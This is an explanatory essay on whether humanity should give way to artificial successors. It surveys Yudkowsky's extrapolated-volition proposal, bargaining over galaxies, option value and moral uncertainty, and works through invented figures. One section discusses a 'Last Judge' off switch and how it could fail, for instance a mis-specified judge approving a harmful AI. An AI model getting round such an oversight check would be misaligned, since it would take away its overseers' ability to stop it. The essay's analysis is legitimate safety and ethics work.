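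Yudkowsky's main defence of counting only living humans is that it is a simple rule people might accept without a fight. If we ought to care about animals or the dead, he adds, our idealised selves can decide to include them. He also points out that the dead can't complain. This may be politically sensible, but Anna would answer that whether someone can complain has nothing to do with how much their well-being matters.

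The majority could instead want successors to take over, and the 20 per cent who are attached to humanity might ask for a guaranteed right not to be replaced. Yudkowsky refuses to put any such rights into the starting procedure, because a minority that wrote in its own idea of an inalienable right would impose it on everyone else. He expects that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be wrong. Ben would probably include humanity's right to continue in his list, and Anna might consider that a mistake.

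### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky allows people to stop the process. The programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. In his words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A veto leaves the world as it was, whereas the power to make changes would let the judge impose her own preferences on everyone.

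The judge's job is difficult because even a very good future would probably shock her. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Some would have been horrified that the federal government had abolished slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so an American of 1800 with an off switch might have used it.

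Suppose the Last Judge sees a future full of happy, admirable artificial minds and no humans. Her horror might be a prejudice like that of the people in 1800, or it might be a sign that the procedure had misunderstood what humanity wanted. She can't tell which by looking at the future, so she would have to rely on her own view of how much it matters that humans continue. A procedure meant to include everyone would then depend on one person's goals.

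A later post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that an off switch doesn't remove the danger of giving an AI a bad target. The switch might fail, or reckless people might remove it. Even careful people might decide the switch was faulty and disable it if it kept stopping their AI, especially if a rival was about to launch something worse.

The post also describes how a working switch could fail to help. In the case it examines, an idealised version of a man named Steve holds the switch. The programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, so their method produces a mind that resembles Steve's in some ways but has different attitudes. This mind knows it didn't come from a human and is uncomfortable overruling humans, so it approves whatever they have started, even an AI that will hurt Steve. Neither Steve nor the AI objects, because Steve doesn't understand the problem and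 the AI is following its definitions.

Something similar could happen with replacement. If the programmers' method wrongly treated attachment to humanity as a bias, it would remove that attachment from the goals of both the public and an idealised judge, who would then not object to a future without humans. The judge in Yudkowsky's original proposal seems to be an ordinary person, who would keep her attachment but might not understand what she was judging. The post compares the switch to a seatbelt, which can protect a sensible driver but endangers one who believes it makes crashes harmless.

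### The idealised generic human

If humanity's volition turned out to be cruel, Yudkowsky would be willing to try something else. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* he suggests extrapolating either an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people or "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. He thinks the programmers should get about three attempts, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). He thinks they would have failed at their task if they went through sixteen options looking for one they liked.

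Whether to replace humanity is a yes-or-no question, so three attempts could be enough for the programmers to get the answer they preferred, if the three starting points did not all lead to the same answer.

A generic human must also have a particular set of goals, and there is more than one way to choose them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of people weigh human and successor well-being equally, while 40 per cent give human well-being ten times as much weight. The average weight on human well-being is then 4.6, but the most common is 1. The table applies both weights to the earlier example, where total well-being is 50 billion for the humans and 200 billion for the successors.

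| Meaning of "generic" | Weight on human well-being | Value of the human world (billions) | Value of the successors' world (billions) | Preferred world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.6 | 230 | 200 | Human |
| Most common | 1 | 50 | 200 | Successors' |

Idealisation wouldn't necessarily correct a badly chosen weight, because a person can be consistent and well informed with either one. When the procedure extrapolates everyone, strong disagreement shows up as a lack of coherence, and the AI can hold back. A single generic human has nobody to disagree with, so whatever weight the programmers give it could determine the answer for all of humanity.

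The push towards altruism has the same problem. If altruism means equal concern for every being that can be happy, the push would bring the weight closer to 1 and favour the successors. If it means devotion to other people, it might raise the weight and favour humans. The programmers would have to decide which kind they meant, and in doing so could settle the question themselves.

Yudkowsky's later fallback, on the Arbital page, avoids this by keeping the whole population. The AI first works out what everyone's idealised goals would recommend. It then checks whether the result is acceptable under the idealised goals of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed. If it isn't, the AI removes the parts of people's idealised goals that would ignore everyone else if they had enough power, and tries again. If the second result also fails the check, the AI shuts down.

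This procedure would exclude someone who wanted to force replacement on everybody, and someone who would take the whole universe for humans without caring what others wanted. It would not exclude a considerate Anna or Ben, so they might still disagree. The contributors would have more power than other people, but only to refuse an outcome, which would make it harder for a few successionists among them to bring about replacement.

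### Giving each side its share

People may not need to agree on one future if they can divide the resources and have different ones. Yudkowsky considered starting with an AI that grants each individual's own wish, but rejected this because the programmers would have to permanently decide how those individuals could affect each other. He says a collective procedure can later decide to give people individual control, but an individual procedure can't become collective. In the essay on convergence, Forethought considers another approach, in which groups with different moral views bargain and trade.

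Trade works best between people who value different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he could probably buy most of the coins, because most of their owners would rather have the money.

People who want humanity to flourish near home might reach a similar compromise with people who want as much well-being as possible, wherever it is. The first group could have the Milky Way, and the second could have every other galaxy our descendants can reach. Bostrom's offer of a galaxy for humanity was a compromise between two concerns that one person might have, but here they belong to different people.

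Suppose 80 per cent of people are on the human side and a flourishing Milky Way would satisfy them completely. The other 20 per cent are on the successors' side and value every galaxy equally. For simplicity, suppose also that they consider a galaxy worthless unless successors live there. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach. The table shows how much each side gets of what it wants.

| Arrangement | Human side | Successors' side |
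|---|---|---|
| Human side takes everything | 100% | 0% |
| Successors' side takes everything | 0% | 100% |
| Each side takes galaxies in proportion to its numbers, including the Milky Way for humans | 100% | 20% |
| Humans take the Milky Way and successors take the rest | 100% | 99.999999995% |

In the third arrangement the human side owns 16 billion galaxies but needs only one. It could trade the others for something it cares about more, such as help in protecting the Milky Way. It might also want more resources soon, for people alive today, while the successors' side might be happy to wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention different attitudes to time, place and risk as reasons to trade.

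Under this arrangement humanity would survive with a whole galaxy to live in, so successors wouldn't have replaced it. The deal requires little sacrifice because the human side cares where its resources are and the successors' side doesn't. If both sides had to live on Earth, the successors could want any field or power station that humans kept, as in Shiller's argument.

The two sides also have much less to trade if the human side wants as many happy humans as possible. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to numbers then gives one side 80 per cent of what it wants and the other 20 per cent. If all galaxies are alike, neither side can gain one without the other losing one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with similar values can have especially little to offer each other. Two people who worship different gods may find it harder to trade with each other than with an environmentalist.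 Similarly, someone who wants a universe of happy humans and someone who wants a universe of happy successors agree about nearly everything except who should live there.

Both sides might do better if a single population could satisfy them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a society that is both blissful and wise, which would please people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom. Enhanced descendants of humans could have a similar role if the human side cared more about descent than biology, and if these descendants could live nearly as well as the best artificial minds on the same resources.

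A bargain might also become harder to strike later, because the human side may no longer be easy to satisfy. People who have become immensely rich may already have everything they want nearby and start to care mainly about having more galaxies.

### Where the bargain fails

Threats could destroy much of the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gave her some of his resources. In a bargain over successors, someone could similarly threaten to create millions of suffering artificial minds, which would put pressure on the people who cared about such minds.

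A note to *Convergence and Compromise* shows how much damage people could do by carrying out even a few threats. Suppose carrying them out uses 1 per cent of all resources and does as much harm as possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 99 − 1, or 98 per cent of what it could have been. If they count a hundred times as much, it is worth 99 − 100, or less than nothing. Laws against blackmail might help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that groups with different values could agree on a system that reliably prevented such threats.

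Spiteful people would be a problem even if they weren't bluffing. Bostrom has proposed a parliamentary model, in which each moral view can concentrate its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. This could let a small group with a strong attachment to humanity protect it from a majority that didn't much care. But in a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to the way the bargaining begins. In Bostrom's original version, if the delegates can't agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator.

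Suppose that people bargain over the future, and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. 99 per cent of people would create heaven for everyone, but 1 per cent want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to an ordinary person, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The spiteful 1 per cent could therefore demand the entire future in exchange for not hurting anyone. Yudkowsky concluded that bargaining should not start from a random choice of dictator.

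Division also works badly when people object to what others do with their share. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, according to which a future run by artificial successors might seem empty of what we care about today. He contrasts it with Faggella's hope for a worthy successor and says only that the two sides might be able to trade. If someone on the human side values a human Milky Way at 100 and successors in all the other galaxies at −150, the division is worth −50 to her, and she would rather leave those other galaxies empty.

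Moorhouse also describes a person who is easier to satisfy. She wants her own neighbourhood to be the way she likes it, and the rest of the universe to contain nothing morally repugnant. The successors' side could promise her no slavery or torture in its galaxies, but it could not satisfy someone who found any civilisation without humans repugnant. A follower of Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, would object to what both sides did with their shares.

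Majority rule can also prevent a bargain, even when one would require the majority to give up almost nothing. The 80 per cent on the human side could ban successors everywhere, which would gain them nothing they needed and deny the other 20 per cent nearly everything they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to the laws in most rich countries against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most people don't particularly value but a minority values highly. If the successors' side were the majority, it could vote to take the Milky Way too, for a gain of one part in 20 billion. In either case the minority would have little to bargain with, because the majority could vote to take the minority's share. A division would protect both sides only if each had a secure claim to some of the resources before the bargaining began.

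## Choosing under doubt when the choice cannot be undone

Someone who thinks replacement would probably be better may still have good reason to put it off, because humanity can make way for successors later but can't undo its own extinction. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

### A model of waiting

Suppose replacement would be better with probability p. Choosing it gains G if it is better and loses L if it is worse, so choosing it now has an expected value of pG − (1 − p)L. Humanity could instead wait and study the question. With probability q, it later finds the right answer and acts on it. If replacement turns out to be better, humanity then gains G − d, where d is the value lost to the delay. In every other case things stay as they are, at value 0. Waiting therefore has an expected value of qp(G − d).

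The table uses invented figures, with G and L both 100, d at 1 and q at 0.5.

| Probability that replacement is better | Acting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −20 | 19.8 | Waiting |
| 0.6 | 20 | 29.7 | Waiting |
| 0.9 | 80 | 44.55 | Acting now |

In the second row, replacement is probably better, but waiting is still the better choice because it avoids a 40 per cent chance of losing 100. In the third row, a mistake is unlikely, and waiting gives up about half the expected gain because humanity has only an even chance of ever acting. The two choices are equally good when p is about 0.66. In general, acting now is better if p exceeds L ÷ (G + L − q(G − d)). Changing one figure at a time moves this threshold as follows.

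| Change | Acting now is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| Humanity is more likely to choose well later (q = 0.9) | 0.90 |
| Humanity is less likely to choose well later (q = 0.1) | 0.53 |
| A mistake would be ten times as bad (L = 1,000) | 0.95 |
| Delay would cost half the gain (d = 50) | 0.57 |

People dispute all of these inputs. The value of p depends partly on whether successors would be conscious and whether attachment to humanity is a mistake. Someone who thinks humanity's survival has great value in itself will choose a large L. The hardest input to estimate is q, because it combines the chance that people will find the right answer with the chance that they will act on it. Estimating it also means assuming that there is a right answer. If Street is right that what is valuable for people follows from the values they already hold, that answer could change as their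 values change.

Replacement might also be less final than the model assumes. Successors wiser than us could reconsider the decision, and if they had kept human DNA and libraries, they might be able to bring the species back. Nobody could reconsider in an empty world, so the argument for waiting is stronger against extinction without successors than against replacement.

### Later mistakes and lost chances

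In the model, later generations never replace humanity by mistake, but in reality they might. Let r be the chance that they would choose replacement if it were worse. Waiting is then worth qp(G − d) − r(1 − p)L. With p at 0.6 and r at 0.3, this is 29.7 − 12 = 17.7, less than the 20 from acting now. So someone who expects future generations to be fairly careless has less reason to leave the decision to them.

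*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a terrible future would probably be unable or unwilling to end it, since people who could reflect carefully and work together would not have let things get so bad. The essay is about futures full of suffering, but the same problem affects replacement, because a brutal human empire would be very unlikely to step aside even though the case for replacing it would be strong.

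Suppose that replacement is better, but nobody knows by how much. There is an even chance that humans will build a decent world, where the gain from replacement would be 20 and people would accept it with probability 0.9. Otherwise they will build a terrible world, where the gain would be 180 and the rulers would accept it with probability 0.1. The average gain is still 100 and the average q is still 0.5. But if nothing is lost by waiting, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 180, or 18, rather than the 50 we would get by multiplying the averages. With p at 0.6, waiting is worth 10.8, and acting now is better.

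This is a serious objection to the simple model, but it isn't a good argument for hurrying. Successors could also build a terrible world and refuse to end it, which is a reason to make L larger. The essay recommends working now to prevent the worst futures instead of choosing extinction, and that work would make waiting safer.

Some choices could become impossible even in a fairly good future. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the essay quotes, warns that if people settle distant stars before they have thought enough about morality, they may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards. No single decision could then replace or protect humanity everywhere.

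Values may also drift. A commenter on the essay says the argument for keeping options open works best when the same person will make the later choice, and doesn't trust humanity to choose as the commenter would. Anna might worry that future generations will become more attached to humans and never agree to be replaced. But if they became more attached by thinking more carefully, she would have to explain why her present goals deserve more trust than theirs. Her worry is more reasonable if she expects propaganda or a dictator to change people's minds.

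Finally, waiting could mean a great loss. If ten billion successors would be alive at any time, each for a hundred years, a delay of a thousand years means 100 billion fewer of them will ever live. Bostrom called losses of this kind "astronomical waste" in the title of a 2003 paper. In the model, though, d matters relative to G. If the successors' civilisation would last a billion years, a thousand years is a millionth of it, and d is only 0.0001 when G is 100. The larger the future, the less a fixed delay matters compared with making the right choice. The exception is a delay that permanently reduces what the successors could achieve, for example because a rival civilisation reached most of the galaxies first.

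### Whether human survival is a good bet

The model sets the value of human life continuing at 0 and measures other outcomes against it. Compared with an empty world, though, humanity's future could be very good or very bad. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz try to estimate which is more likely. They add up the well-being of all sentient beings and think nearly everything at stake depends on what happens if humanity or its descendants, which might be digital, settle space. A favourable estimate would therefore count against an empty world, but it wouldn't show that biological humans should stay.

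Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine today's world spread across other planets. The result depends on how much animals count, because settlers might take wild animals with them, and most small wild animals live briefly and die painfully. The total is positive if beings count in proportion to their number of neurons, but negative if they count in proportion to the square root of that number. If a human has 100 billion neurons and an insect has a million, one human counts as much as 100,000 insects on the first method and about 316 on the second. Brauner and Grosse-Holz admit that changing some of their other assumptions could reverse the result again.

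They argue more generally that future agents may share the goals we would have after reflection, or care about things that leave us indifferent, but are very unlikely to want exactly what we would hate. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, has no particular dislike of flourishing lives. Agents would therefore put far more resources into making good futures good than into making bad futures bad.

The weakness of this argument is that people can do enormous harm without wanting to, as farmers do when they keep chickens in cages. Future agents might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools, and nobody knows how such minds would feel if their makers didn't care. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, but think even a little concern for these minds would do much to protect them. They conclude that space settlement has positive expected value on most views that count only well-being, though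 not on views that care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.

A pessimist about humanity's future may have less reason to prefer extinction than it seems, because another civilisation might take humanity's place. Suppose she values humanity's future at −10 and an empty universe at 0, and thinks human extinction would leave a 30 per cent chance of another civilisation with a future worth −20. Extinction would then have an expected value of −6, so she would gain 4 from it rather than 10.

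Brauner and Grosse-Holz also consider whether later generations could decide for themselves to stop settling space. To improve on our decision, those generations would need better values or better knowledge, enough unselfishness to act on what they had learned, and enough coordination to stop every group that wanted to go ahead. Replacement would have similar requirements. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up values for four equally likely cases.

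| View we would hold after reflection | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters as well | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good agents can decide not to settle space, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. The −100 doesn't change, because indifferent agents would settle space anyway. In a separate model, in which the value of the future probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option value was 0.07.

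These results suggest that option value is usually positive but not large enough to decide the question. Waiting may be worth more in the case of replacement, because much of the uncertainty there is about which values are right. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that option value is higher for someone with this kind of uncertainty than for someone who mostly doubts that future people will be good. A person who is already certain of her moral view has less to gain from waiting, since later generations could only correct her beliefs about the facts.

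### Caution about risk

All these calculations let a chance of gain cancel an equal chance of loss. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for future people, we should give extra weight to bad outcomes. One way to do this is to start with the value of the worst outcome and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. With p at 0.6, acting now is worth −100 + 0.36 × 200, or −28. Waiting has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 99, which is worth 0.09 × 99, or about 8.9. Under this rule, acting now is better only if p is above about 0.76, up from about 0.66.

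But the same caution could favour having no future at all. If humanity's future had a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −100, it would also be worth −28, so an empty world, worth 0, would be better. Mogensen rejects the arguments that people must be so cautious on behalf of future generations. Someone who invokes caution against replacement would have to explain why it doesn't also count against survival.

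### When competition decides

Humanity might never make the decision. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases. The writer Jared Diamond called farming humanity's worst mistake, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

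Replacement could happen in a similar way. Suppose the idealised goals of every country favoured a large human population. Each country might still hand more land and power to digital minds, because any that refused would fall behind. Even if everyone's idealised goals favoured happy and admirable successors, competition could produce the joyless workers that Bostrom describes. Competition could also change what people value, so that by the time anyone could choose, they would no longer have our current goals.

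Many competitive disadvantages seem to last in the modern world. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure is temporary. People are now far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every inefficient practice. If growth and invention slow, the pressure might return.

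Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Separate groups could coordinate without one. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands were safe from farmers until sailors could reach them.

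The chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each had a 60 per cent chance of arising, given that the previous ones hadn't, the chance that all three are missing would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent. For that figure to fall below 1 per cent, each would need about a 79 per cent chance of arising. Assadi gives no estimate, but uses this reasoning to argue that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary one. The calculation leaves out the chance that extinction or an AI takeover happens first.

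The chance that competition will take over favours acting now only if humanity's power to choose is likely to decline. If competition is equally likely to take over whether humanity acts or waits, and the result would be the same, that chance reduces the difference between the two choices without changing which is better. Humanity's power to choose might instead increase, since advanced AI systems that didn't age could preserve a civilisation's values and be reset if their goals drifted. Trying to gain more control also has risks, because a world government could become a tyranny, and a tyranny with no free neighbours might last a very long time.

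### Weighing theories by credence

Moral theories can disagree about how much is at stake as well as about which world is better, and a single probability that replacement is better leaves out the disagreement about stakes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a way to include both. A person estimates how good each option is on each theory, multiplies each estimate by her credence in that theory (how likely she thinks it is to be true), and adds up the results for each option. She then chooses the option with the highest total.

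Suppose she is almost sure that humanity's survival has great value of its own, but gives the total view a 1 per cent chance of being right.

| Theory | Credence | Value of replacement compared with a human future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival has great value | 99% | −100 | −99 |
| Total view | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The sum is 9,901, so she should choose replacement even though she is 99 per cent sure it would be worse. If she then moved a tenth of a percentage point of her credence from the first theory to one on which replacement was worth −100 million, the sum would fall by about 100,000 and she should keep humanity. Critics call this fanaticism, because the theory with the highest stakes determines the choice however unlikely it is. A defender could reply that we also take precautions against unlikely disasters such as reactor failures, but engineers can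 estimate that risk from how often reactors fail, and there is no such frequency from which to estimate the probability that the total view is true.

Large populations make the problem worse. Suppose someone whose life is worth 20 joins ten people with an average of 10. On the average view, the gain is about 0.9. If she joins ten billion such people, the gain is only about a billionth. But on a critical-level view with a level of 5, her life adds 15 in either case. Mogensen reports an argument by Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord that, in a big enough population, the critical-level view will outweigh the average view, even for someone who thinks it much less likely to be true. The total view has the same advantage, and Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* that some asymmetric views do too. Someone unsure whether to accept the total view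 or one of these asymmetric views might have to favour a vast number of successors or none at all, depending on small changes in her credences.

Stakes are also hard to compare across theories, since a unit of value on one isn't obviously equal to a unit on another. One proposal rescales the theories so that each has the same spread of values across the available options. If the only options are replacement and a human future, the difference between them is then the same size on every theory. Set that difference at 1, and with 1 per cent credence that replacement is better and 99 per cent that it is worse, replacement scores 0.01 − 0.99 = −0.98 relative to a human future, so it is rejected. This keeps an unlikely theory with enormous stakes from swamping the others, but with only two options it also stops stakes from mattering at all. Someone with 51 per cent credence in a theory that slightly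 favoured replacement would have to choose it, even if she had 49 per cent credence in a theory on which it was a catastrophe.

### A parliament of theories

The parliamentary model, which Bostrom proposed in 2006 and developed with Ord, can also guide one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and the delegates bargain and then vote.

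Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer a system in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If 60 delegates supported a human future and 40 supported replacement, replacement would have a 40 per cent chance. A theory with 1 per cent credence would have one delegate in a hundred, so it couldn't dominate the decision merely because it implied that a million times as much was at stake. But its delegate could trade votes on other matters for support on the one most important under that theory.

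Probably neither side would want to leave the result to chance. Suppose each side values its favourite world at 100 and the other side's at 0, while a world shared by humans and successors is worth 90 to the human side and 80 to the successors' side. The lottery is worth 60 to the human side and 40 to the successors' side, so both would do better by voting for the shared world. They might also agree to postpone replacement until people understood consciousness better. If no compromise was acceptable, the parliament would have to settle humanity's survival by lottery.

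That gamble would be especially dangerous if the parliament could repeat it, because a later vote could reverse a decision to keep humanity but not a decision to replace it. If replacement had a 10 per cent chance in each of ten votes, the chance that humanity survived them all would be only about 35 per cent. Bostrom (2009) called the parliament a metaphor and admitted that it was somewhat under-determined. Someone would have to decide, among other rules, whether a defeated proposal can return. The human side's delegates would have good reason to insist on a single vote, or to offer the other side a larger share of the world's resources in return for never holding one.
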